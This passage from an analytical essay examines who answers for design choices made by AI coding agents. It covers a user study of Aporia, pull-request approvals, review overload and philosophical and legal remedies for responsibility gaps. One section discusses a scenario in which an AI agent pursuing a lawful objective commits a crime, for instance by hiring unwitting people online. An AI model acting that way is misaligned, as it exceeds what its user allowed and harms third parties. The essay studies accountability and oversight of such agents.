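After each task, participants described the rules their program followed, without access to the code or the running program. The researchers turned each description into a grid. One cell, for example, recorded whether an unrelated user could open a paper's PDF. They filled in a second grid from the code and compared the two.

| Average result | Aporia | Claude Code | Statistically significant? |
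|---|---|---|---|
| Described rules that conflicted with the code | 4.7% | 12.1% | Yes |
| Described rules that the code followed | 94% | 88% | Yes |
| Number of rules described | 10.93 | 10.43 | No |
| Number of rules in the code left undescribed | 1.71 | 2.57 | No |

Participants also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia. This count is less exact because the researchers had to divide participants' messages to Claude Code into separate decisions by hand.

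One participant, P12, wrote that "unrelated users can see nothing". The code hid a paper's other details from these users but had no access check on the PDF, so they could still open it. This was a slip, because P12 had a clear policy and the code broke it. Kasibatla and colleagues don't say which assistant P12 was using.

Another participant, P3, described who could review a paper but not how the form ordered the names. The code listed them alphabetically. That order could be a design decision, since an administrator who picks from the top of the list would give more work to people whose names come early in the alphabet. P3 had said nothing false about the order, so the comparison counted it as undescribed.

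The rules that participants did not describe are the closest match to the organiser's problem, but the evidence about them is the weakest. Participants left about a third fewer rules undescribed with Aporia, but the data are consistent with anything from a 60% reduction to a 12% increase. Participants may also have noticed some of these rules and thought them too minor to mention. The study is therefore good evidence that Aporia made people more accurate about the choices they described, but not that it reduced the number of choices they never noticed.

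Having to explain a program made some participants realise how little they had considered. Seven of the 14 voiced doubts while describing what they had built with Claude Code. P3 said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." The researchers saw nothing similar with Aporia. An organiser who had to explain his page to an angry author might realise the same thing, but by then reviewers would already have seen the names.

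People can answer questions without thinking about them. P9 admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some. P9 also added a rule to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, although the program had no data on either. A full Decision Bank could therefore make a user look more thoughtful than they were.

The study had only 14 participants, eight of them students. The sessions were short, the tasks were deliberately full of open choices, and Aporia's designers ran the study and coded the grids themselves. They don't claim that the method suits small, well-defined jobs such as fixing bugs. Aporia also records only choices that a test can check, and it can leave out an important question. Even so, with the same model, participants had a more accurate picture of their program when the product prompted them to make decisions. What users know about an agent's choices therefore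 depends partly on how the provider designs the product.

### What an approval proves

The organiser accepted the agent's plan, and a record of this would show that someone using his account had clicked a button. Software teams have a more formal procedure. A programmer or an agent proposes a change in a "pull request", colleagues review it, and someone with permission merges it into the program.

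Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, a preprint, compared the controls on this procedure with providers' terms of service, building on Treude's study of the terms alone. They archived 121 items, including documentation for four coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They then divided the work into nine events:

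1. assigning a task
2. producing and approving a plan
3. writing the change
4. opening a pull request
5. running automated checks
6. reviewing the change
7. approving it
8. merging it
9. deploying it, which means putting it into use

For each event, Farrag and Saber noted who may act, who is recorded as acting, who must check the work and what record remains. They noted who bears the consequences only once per provider, because no provider's terms divide responsibility by event. A second person independently repeated 25 of their decisions about checks and agreed on 23. Their claims that something was missing from the documentation were less reliable. Other readers tested eight of these claims and found five wrong, which Farrag and Saber then corrected.

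Most usefully, they distinguish whether the product holds work until a check is done from whether a person does the check.

| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Work has to wait | By default, GitHub runs automated workflows on its agent's pull requests only after a person approves | Cursor's approval product can approve low-risk changes |
| Work can continue | Claude Code's documentation advises users to review changes before merging | Cursor's Bugbot comments on changes but doesn't block them |

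Cursor's approval product rates the risk of each change and can approve it if the rating is below a limit the customer has set. It withholds approval if an AI reviewer has found something that needs a person's attention. But Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the use of any suggestion. Farrag and Saber accept that the product and the terms can be consistent, since someone can delegate an evaluation and still be responsible for it. They object that the documented record doesn't distinguish an approval based on the product's judgement from one based on a person's. In September 2026, GitHub announced that customers could let its AI reviewer approve changes too, though the option is off by default.

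A record that someone approved a change proves little about what they understood. GitHub's control on automated workflows requires a click, which a person can make without reading the code. GitHub's audit log records that a person submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or only commented on it. Farrag and Saber found no documented record showing that a user had done the checking the terms require. They acknowledge that approvals were just as uninformative before coding agents existed. Their evidence comes from documents, so it can't show how carefully teams review code or whether poor records have harmed anyone.

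An approval shows who could have stopped the change, and therefore whom to ask about it, but it is weak evidence that the person knew about any particular design choice.

Approval can also work as a promise, like a lawyer's signature on a court filing. A software team could agree that approving a change means having read it. A reviewer who approved unread code would then be to blame for misleading her colleagues, even if reading it would not have revealed the design choice. But she would not be misleading them if everyone on the team knew that nobody reads the changes.

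### More code than anyone can read

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached it in the tenth month.

| Measure | Before | After |
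|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The company's pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median size of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests per month as before but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

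Reviewers can read code carefully and approve it without commenting, so these figures don't show how much code went unread. They also don't suggest that reviewers took less care over AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review and received slightly more comments. The decline in review therefore probably has more to do with volume.

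The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. It is even weaker evidence about design decisions, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. A single-blind page could run for a whole conference without anyone reversing it. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

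A larger survey suggests that AI reviewers alone don't solve the problem. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. Of those asked about changes in their own reviewing, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed.

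An AI reviewer should help people notice design decisions by dealing with small faults and leaving them more time for the rest. But more respondents agreed than disagreed that code authors now discussed designs with them less in advance. Reviewers may therefore first encounter a choice in finished code. This would matter less if an agent could easily rewrite the code, but the reviewer would still have to notice the choice.

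Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, provides a more extreme example. One engineer reportedly supervised an AI-driven port of it that came to 535,496 lines in 11 days. To estimate how long it would take to read that much code, one can use a rate from Kemerer and Paulk (2009), *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*. They studied programmers reviewing their own work and found that 200 lines an hour or fewer was an effective rate. Even then, the programmers caught only somewhat more than half of the defects in their code. If the engineer read every line once at that rate, the reading would take

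535,496 ÷ 200 ≈ 2,677 hours,

or about 67 weeks of 40 hours. In 11 eight-hour days, the engineer could read 17,600 lines, which is about 3% of the total. At 1,000 lines an hour, five times the effective rate, the whole port would still take more than 13 weeks. The median respondent to Newman and colleagues spent six to ten hours a week on review. At ten hours a week and 200 lines an hour, reading the port would take over five years.

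The supervision may still have been careful. A port is one of the easiest large jobs to supervise without reading the code, because the old program already settles most of what the new one should do. A new product of the same size would leave far more undecided. Many lines of code also contain no design decisions, so a supervisor with a reliable list of the decisions might need to read only a small part of the code. But it is hard to get such a list without first reading everything.

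### Approval without understanding

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that when agents produce enough changes, nobody can be responsible for each one. They define a responsibility vacuum for a decision D as follows:

D has occurred, and no one has both authority over D and the capacity to understand D.

Authority is the formal right to make or approve the decision. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the change does and how it could fail. A reviewer can understand each decision if the number needing approval in an hour is no greater than the number she can properly verify in that time. If it is much greater, she has to rely on signs such as a message that all tests have passed, a practice Romanchuk and Bondar call "ritual review". Better tools and training can help her verify more decisions, but a company can always run more agents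 and increase the number that need approval.

The company that He and colleagues studied seems to have moved in this direction, since the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. But Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that beyond some threshold, review suddenly turns from real checking into ritual. They offer no data for this, and a reviewer with too much to read might instead check some changes well and approve the rest on trust.

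Romanchuk and Bondar's argument explains the Bun port better than it explains the conference page. The organiser had only one plan to read and could take as long as he liked, but he still missed the choice. Limiting agents to a pace people can follow, one of the remedies they consider, would not have helped him unless something had also drawn his attention to the review policy.

Even when no one can understand each change, someone decides how many agents to run and how many reviewers to employ. A manager who doubles a team's output without adding reviewers can know that some design choices will probably go unnoticed, even if she can't know which. She has authority over the pace of work and can understand the risk, so she may be to blame for allowing that ignorance, much like the employee who threw away the treadmill's operating booklet.

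In practice, people may blame the reviewer instead. Farrag and Saber use an idea from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, despite having had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. This can happen even in a responsibility vacuum, where nobody meets the conditions for blame.

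An employee who has to approve hundreds of agent-written changes to meet a target fits Elish's description well. Her name is on the approvals, and under the provider's terms, its customer is responsible. Her control depends partly on settings her employer may have chosen. Farrag and Saber identified 15 mechanisms that make work wait for a check, and customers can switch off, leave off or sometimes bypass 13 of them.

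The organiser is a less convincing example of a crumple zone because he chose the agent, set his own pace and could have rejected the plan. His difficulty was that he didn't know what to look for, but he could have asked the agent which choices it had made about who could see what.

### Tests and constraints instead of reading

A user could reply that being responsible for code has never required reading all of it. Programmers rarely read what their compilers produce. A user who stated constraints in advance, ran thorough tests and investigated any failures would have done their duty without reading any of the code.

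This reply is right that reading code is a less reliable safeguard than it seems. Farrag and Saber cite a study of code reviews at Microsoft in which only 14% of comments concerned defects. The volunteers who reviewed Log4j's lookup feature missed its flaw. Tests can also check every new version of a program with little effort, whereas a person has to read the changes again.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated tests can make matters worse, because busy reviewers rely on the results and look at the code less. They say such checks usually cover whether the code is well formed, whether the program builds and whether it passes its existing tests. Passing these checks does not show that the tests are sufficient or that the program does what its user intended. Their description of the limits of tests is fair, but they have not measured whether adding tests makes people less careful.

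In the Aporia study, most participants said they did not always engage with the tests. But five used them to decide what to try out by hand, which was easier because Aporia had grouped the tests by decision. A report that authors can't see reviewers' names is more useful to the organiser than a report that 200 tests have passed, and it might make him wonder whether reviewers can see authors' names.

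Tests are most likely to miss a design decision when nobody has said what the right choice would be:

| Choice | Why the tests pass | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-blind review | No rule says whether reviewers may see authors' names | A table of who can see what |
| Listing reviewers alphabetically | The list contains the right people | A count of how many papers each reviewer gets |
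| Using a paid database | The program works, and the tests don't check the bill | A spending limit |
| Adding an outside library | The library does its job today | A list of everything the agent installed |
| Keeping copies of withdrawn papers | The papers no longer appear on the site | A rule about how long to keep data |

Some of these choices are easy to test once a user has thought of them, such as whether reviewers can see authors' names. Others are harder to express as a test that passes or fails. Kasibatla and colleagues cite optimisation algorithms and compilers, where one choice affects many others.

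A broad constraint can sometimes catch a choice that the user didn't foresee. Suppose the organiser had told the agent to show each group of users only the information he had listed for that group. If he had forgotten about authors' names, reviewers would not have seen them. The rule might also have hidden something that reviewers needed, such as a paper's status, but they would have noticed and complained. An author is much less likely to notice that a reviewer can see her name. It therefore makes sense to set constraints so that mistakes inconvenience people who can report them.

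Constraints need tests too, as P12's program shows. The rule that unrelated users could see nothing was clear and broad, but the code still gave them the PDF. Signing in as an unrelated user and trying every address in the program would have caught this, while opening only the paper's page would have missed it.

How much a user should do also depends on what he knows and what is at stake. The organiser can't be expected to examine the code for unsuitable libraries, but he can judge a review policy. Before putting the page into use, he could have signed in as an author and then as a reviewer to look at the same paper. This would have taken a few minutes and no programming skill. He would probably have seen the names, although he would still have had to realise that they should not be there.

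If a user set sensible limits on access and spending, ran tests and tried the program from each person's point of view, but missed a choice that harmed someone, he could give that person a good account of what he had checked and why. It would usually be unfair to blame him. He could also ask the agent to list the choices it had made, but the agent might leave out the one that mattered.

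## Who should answer when no person made the choice?

When an AI tool makes a harmful design choice that the provider did not foresee and a careful user did not notice, there may be nobody to blame. This would be a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, and philosophers still disagree about whether such gaps exist.

To test this, we need to change the conference page story slightly, because a reviewer who marks down a rival on purpose is an obvious person to blame. Suppose instead that every reviewer acted in good faith but, without noticing, gave slightly lower marks to authors they had never heard of, and a junior author's paper narrowly missed acceptance as a result. The organiser had read the plan carefully and tried out the page, but it never occurred to him that reviewers could see authors' names. Nobody at the provider knew that its model tends to choose single-blind review.

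### The argument step by step

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The bombing is not a targeting error. Perhaps the aircraft's software has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks whom a court should try for the war crime: the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft, or the machine itself. He finds none of these answers satisfactory. Combined with Matthias's account of control and applied to the conference page, his argument runs as follows:

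1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts.
2. The organiser did not meet these conditions, because he did not know there was a choice to make about authors' names.
3. The provider did not meet them either, because nobody there chose single-blind review or could have predicted it.
4. The coding agent cannot be responsible, because nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment.
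5. There are no other candidates.
6. So nobody is responsible for the harm to the author.
7. Somebody ought to be responsible for a harm of this kind.

If claims 6 and 7 are both true, there is a responsibility gap. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so it must change its moral practice and laws. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons at all.

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts replies to the responsibility gap into those that deny it exists, those that accept it without much concern, and those that treat it as a serious problem. Much of the disagreement is about which premise to reject.

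### What the organiser controlled

Premise 2, which clears the organiser, leaves out his earlier decision to use a coding agent and put its page into service. Calderonio similarly traces responsibility back to whoever pressed a machine's start button. But when the robots in his imaginary factory redesign a car, even he thinks it may be too much to attribute the whole outcome to that person.

Himmelreich (2019) makes a similar case about autonomous weapons. He accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, but argues that commanders do have control over whether the weapons inflict harm. More generally, he suggests that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. The organiser was in command of the coding agent at least in the sense that he could have kept its page out of use.

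Sparrow considers the argument that an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible for what it does. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and he is responsible if they do. Sparrow objects that an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the officer's orders influence its behaviour but do not determine it. The more the weapon decides, the greater the risk of punishing the officer for something he did not control.

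This is a good objection to treating the machine's choice as the officer's own, but he can still be responsible for taking the risk. Similarly, the organiser did not choose single-blind review, but he chose to rely on an agent that fills in details, and he could expect it to fill in some he had not thought about. Tracing the harm back to that decision shows that he took a risk, but whether he is to blame depends on whether it was a reasonable risk to take with other people's papers.

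Culpable ignorance also requires an earlier fault. In the original story, the organiser skimmed the plan, so his ignorance was arguably his own fault and there was no gap in responsibility. In the new version, he escapes blame only because he was careful. Real users are often less careful, so many apparent gaps would disappear if someone checked what the user had skipped.

### What the provider could have known

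Sparrow gives two reasons for not blaming the programmers of an autonomous weapon. They may have warned buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyers take on that risk. An autonomous system can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

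Matthias adds that someone who trains a neural network can find out what it has learned only by trying inputs and watching the outputs. If the network keeps learning while people use it, even those tests go out of date.

A coding agent's model usually stays the same between releases, so its provider can still test it. Engineers could submit the organiser's request a thousand times and count how often the agent chose single-blind review. The count would reveal the tendency that caused the harm here, although Matthias dismisses such statistics because they can't guarantee what a machine will do on a particular occasion.

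The provider can't test every request its users might make, but it doesn't need to foresee this particular choice. It could train the agent to ask before deciding who can see personal information. Matthias himself concedes that a lift manufacturer could be responsible for selling adaptive lifts if its manual did not properly warn of the dangers, even if it could not have predicted a particular failure.

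The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that there are responsibility gaps. They think some harms caused by machines are nobody's fault, and that any blame for the others falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They see the real problem as a "control gap", which exists when a machine does not keep its risks at a morally acceptable level. This focus is useful because a provider can close a control gap before anyone is harmed. But it does not settle what the author is owed if an acceptably safe system harms her anyway.

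### Other candidates

Premise 5, that there are no other candidates, is false in the conference story because the programme chair still answers for the review policy, whoever set it. Kiener (2025) argues that AI typically creates "responsibility abundance" instead of a gap, because many parties are responsible for the harm. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke similarly replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. The comparison with software is imperfect because a provider and its customers have no common superior to divide the duties between them.

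Premise 4, which rules out the machine, has stronger support. Sparrow grants that people could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it. But he thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us. If we later learned it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. No coding agent clearly meets this standard. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes Sparrow's objection, but even a successful defence of punishing robots would not give the author another review.

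Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but can't bear full responsibility for them. He thinks their commanders don't control them enough to be easily held responsible for what they do. One could answer that recruiting children is a grave wrong in itself, so the commander is to blame whatever a particular child does. That answer wouldn't apply to the organiser, because using a coding agent isn't wrong in itself.

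In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) argues that technology does not create a responsibility gap. He treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can accommodate new kinds of technology. People can criticise and correct a coding agent, but there is dispute about whether that amounts to holding it responsible. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon point out that the debate about AI repeats an older one about the importance of "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude. Someone who thinks responsibility depends on whether resentment is appropriate will probably still see a gap, even if correcting the agent works well.

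### What exactly is missing

Premise 7, that somebody ought to be responsible, is ambiguous because there are several kinds of responsibility. Calderonio counts Santoni de Sio and Mecacci among those who accept that there is a gap but think it can be solved. They divide it into four:

| Gap | What is missing | The conference page |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame | There may be nobody, if everyone was careful |
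| Moral accountability | A person who can explain the outcome to others | The organiser can explain what he checked, but not why the agent chose single-blind review |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a public decision to citizens | This would matter if a state research council used the page to award grants |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Nobody had the task of looking for choices that the request left open |

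These gaps need different remedies. A better record of the agent's work would help the organiser explain what happened, but it would not make anyone blameworthy. Assigning someone to look for unrequested choices could prevent the harm, so there would be nothing to blame anyone for.

Sparrow's argument for premise 7 is specific to war. He thinks respect for enemies requires that someone be responsible for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and the reasons for the killing. He accepts that nobody can justly be held responsible for some individual accidents, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, agrees that responsibility must stay with the people who decide to use force, but adds that refusing to use AI can also be wrong if it could reasonably have reduced civilian harm.

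Software design rarely involves killing, and people already tolerate accidents for which nobody is to blame. Matthias notes that insurance and taxation spread the costs of such accidents. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. That may be true when every option is terrible and a machine can spare people the choice. But choosing a type of blind review is not tragic, and a programme chair gains nothing valuable by avoiding it.

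The author can therefore accept that nobody was to blame and still ask for an explanation, a new review and perhaps compensation. But someone must have a duty to provide them.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

The user could accept these duties before the agent starts work. A similar proposal for military robots, called "blank check" responsibility, has a person of sufficiently high standing agree beforehand to answer for whatever a robot does. That person needs no other connection to the robot's actions. The advantage is that everyone knows whom to ask.

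In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) also puts most of the responsibility on those who accept a system's output. He uses promise theory, an account of how independent parties cooperate, which starts from the rule that nobody can promise on someone else's behalf. A supplier can offer a service, but the recipient decides whether to accept it. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle.

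Burgess applies it to each step of an AI system's work. A language model recommends an action, but the program around it, which he calls the AI agent, does not have to follow the recommendation, so the program is responsible if it does. Its owner has ultimate responsibility for the program, and the end user has final responsibility for using the whole chain of services. The user accepts responsibility for safe use by agreeing to the terms and conditions, but the provider is still responsible for serious bugs. He thinks attempts to blame the provider are bound to end in "frustration and conflict".

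Asking what each party promised helps show who should answer. The provider offered to write code and the organiser accepted, but neither promised anything about authors' names. The learned society had promised authors anonymity in writing, so it has to answer for breaking that promise no matter who chose single-blind review.

The Downstream Principle itself is less convincing. A catcher can see the ball coming, whereas the organiser couldn't reject a choice he had not noticed. He was also not the last person in the chain. The author accepted the conference's offer to review her paper, so by the same reasoning she would be responsible for the harm to herself. Burgess avoids this result by making the AI agent responsible for cleaning up harm to third parties, but that rule does not follow from the principle. He also admits that negligence could shift the balance of blame, and that a system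 of many agents may have no single place where responsibility ends.

Accepting responsibility in advance doesn't give anyone more control. An employee who must accept such terms to keep her job would become a moral crumple zone by contract, and Sparrow's worry about punishing officers unfairly applies to her too. If a volunteer organiser accepts liability for losses he could never pay, the people he harms will still go uncompensated.

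### Making the provider pay

Under strict liability, the provider would compensate people for harmful design choices even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The Product Liability Directive imposes similar liability for certain kinds of damage, though not for an unfair review. Strict liability would spread the cost among customers and give the provider a reason to look for harmful tendencies in its agent.

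*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers strict liability in criminal law. In the paper's scenario closest to a design decision, a user gives an AI agent a lawful objective and the agent commits a crime while pursuing it. The agent might hire people online who don't know they are taking part in a crime. The user and the hired people may have no criminal intent, and the law does not recognise criminal intent in software. Krook proposes strict liability for developers where there is public harm or systemic risk, and also for users and hired people where the risk is common knowledge.

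The main difficulty is that the provider often lacks the information to choose well. It does not know what the society promised its authors, while the organiser could find out with one email. If the provider always paid, the organiser would have less reason to ask.

Liability could also distort the agent's choices. Matthias describes a lung cancer diagnosis program whose designers made it much more likely to raise a false alarm, the less dangerous error for patients, than to miss a cancer. A provider worried about claims might instead choose the error that costs it least. Its agent could, for example, hide so much information that the conference page was barely usable, because few people sue over inconvenience.

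### Objective standards

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended, so a company might escape them by delegating work to software that has no intentions. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin therefore propose objective standards for AI systems, which they describe as risky agents without intentions. The law could attribute an intention to a system based on what it did, or hold its conduct to a standard such as reasonable care. The people and companies that design and deploy the system would bear the consequences.

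A court could avoid the dispute about machine minds by comparing the coding agent with a competent consultant. It would not need to ask whether the agent "wanted" reviewers to see authors' names.

But reasonable consultants often disagree about design decisions. Single-blind review is a respectable policy, so an agent that chose it would meet most standards for what to choose. The author would have a better case if the standard also required the agent to ask before making important choices, as a human consultant should. Someone would still have to decide which choices were important enough to ask about.

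### Making the AI system a legal person

Legal personhood would let an injured person claim against the AI system itself. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposes five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense, to avoid disputes about whether they have minds. Leibo and colleagues suggest that AI agents could have registered capital or insurance to pay claims, similar to the *peculium* in ancient Rome. This was a separate fund that a slave owner could give a slave to do business with, and the owner's liability for that business was limited to the fund's value.

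They considered a simpler rule requiring every AI system to have an identifiable owner or guardian. They think it would not be enough, because an owner can die or stay hidden while the system keeps running. Even a known owner might avoid liability by arguing that he could not foresee what the system would do.

But if the owner is known, the fund could protect him more than the victim. Suppose a coding agent has a fund of 10,000 and causes a loss of 50,000. If the owner's liability stops at the fund, the victim is left 40,000 short. If the owner has to pay the rest, the victim gains little from the agent's legal personhood, because she could have claimed from the owner anyway. Compulsory insurance could cover the loss in either case without making the agent a legal person. Krook also finds it unsatisfying, for practical reasons, to hold AI agents themselves responsible. Personhood is therefore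 most useful for AI systems without a traceable owner.

### Dividing duties by who can prevent the harm

The provider can change how the agent behaves for everyone, while the organiser knows what his conference needs. This suggests giving each the duties they can carry out best. Clatterbuck and colleagues likewise treat responsibility for AI agents as shared by users and developers. The division can vary with the agent's design. If an agent copies its user's attitude to risk, the user should answer for more of its gambles than if the developer had fixed that attitude.

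An example with invented figures shows how costs could guide the division. Suppose an unnoticed design choice causes an average loss of 500 per project. The provider could make its agent ask the user about important choices. This would cost 2 per project and prevent 80% of the loss. The user could also pay for an audit that costs 150 and prevents 90% of the loss. If the two precautions work independently, the audit prevents 90% of whatever loss remains after the question. The total cost is the price of the precautions plus the remaining loss:

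- **Neither:** 500
- **Question alone:** 2 + 0.2 × 500 = 102
- **Audit alone:** 150 + 0.1 × 500 = 200
- **Both:** 2 + 150 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 500 = 162

The total cost is lowest when the provider's agent asks and the user skips the audit. Once the agent asks, an audit reduces the remaining loss from 100 to 10, so it is worth paying for only if it costs less than 90. If the audit cost only 30, the total would be 80 with the audit alone and 42 with both the audit and the question, so doing both would be cheapest.

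The user's duty thus depends on what the provider has done. If the agent doesn't ask, even the audit that costs 150 is worth doing, because it prevents a loss of 450. The provider may also need an incentive to include the question. If it bears none of the loss, it saves 2 per project by leaving the question out, while other people lose 400 unless they take their own precautions.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If users click through the question without thinking, it might prevent only 20% of the loss. The total cost would then be 402 with the question alone and 192 with both the question and the expensive audit, so using both would be the cheapest option. The precautions might also overlap. If the cheap audit would catch everything the question catches, using both costs 2 + 30 + 50 = 82, slightly more than the 80 for the audit alone. A provider would need data from real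 projects to know which assumptions were realistic.

### When each party points to the other

Dividing duties has a serious disadvantage for the victim. She may not know who had which duty, and the provider and the user can each blame the other for missing the problem. Leibo and colleagues note that responsibility becomes harder to sort out when one company supplies the model, another trains it further and a third provides the data.

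Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, offer a partial answer. They call a party responsible for a bad outcome if it could have guaranteed that the outcome would not happen, whatever the others did. In one of their examples, factories A and B each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. A decides first whether to dump its pollutant, and B sees what A has done. Write 1 for dumping and 0 for not dumping, with A's decision first. The outcomes for which nobody is responsible are

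G = {(1, 0), (1, 1)}.

If A dumps its pollutant, B can no longer save the fish. But A could never have guaranteed their survival, because B might have dumped its own pollutant anyway. By this definition, neither is responsible. A could still have prevented this gap in responsibility by holding back, because B could then have saved the fish and would have been responsible if it killed them. Jiang and Naumov therefore say that A has second-order responsibility, meaning responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. They prove that if several parties each decide once, in a fixed order, at least one of them is always responsible at some level.

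They give a less formal example from academic conferences. A committee member who fails to review a paper assigned to her is responsible for the missing review, but if nobody assigned the paper, the chair is responsible.

Like factory A, the provider decides first, in its case whether its agent will ask about choices that affect other people. If the agent asks and the organiser ignores the question, the organiser is responsible for the result. If the agent doesn't ask, the organiser may have no realistic opportunity to decide, and the provider is responsible for that. The comparison is imperfect because the organiser could still have found the problem himself. The definition also concerns only control, so meeting it doesn't show that the provider knew enough to deserve blame.

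### What the cost calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out what anyone deserves. A provider that knew about the tendency and hid it would be much more blameworthy than one that had never noticed it, even if both caused an average loss of 500. The calculation also leaves out how the loss is distributed. An average remaining loss of 100 per project could mean that every project loses 100, or that one project in a thousand loses 100,000. People might reasonably pay more to prevent the second pattern. Finally, the calculation requires putting a price on things like a fair review, which the organiser may value less than the author does.

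It also leaves out the explanation owed to the author. Even if the cheapest arrangement was in place, she would want to know why reviewers could see her name and what the conference would do about it. The learned society should have the duty to answer her first, because it made the promise and can order a new review. The organiser and the programme chair should help it find out what happened. If the provider's agent chose the review policy without asking, the provider should tell the society how that happened and whether other conferences were affected.

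Compensation can follow a similar rule. If the law recognises her loss, she could claim all of it from the society. The society could then recover a share from the provider if the agent should have asked. A small society might struggle to pay while it argued with a large provider about that share, so it would need insurance or a quick way to settle the dispute.
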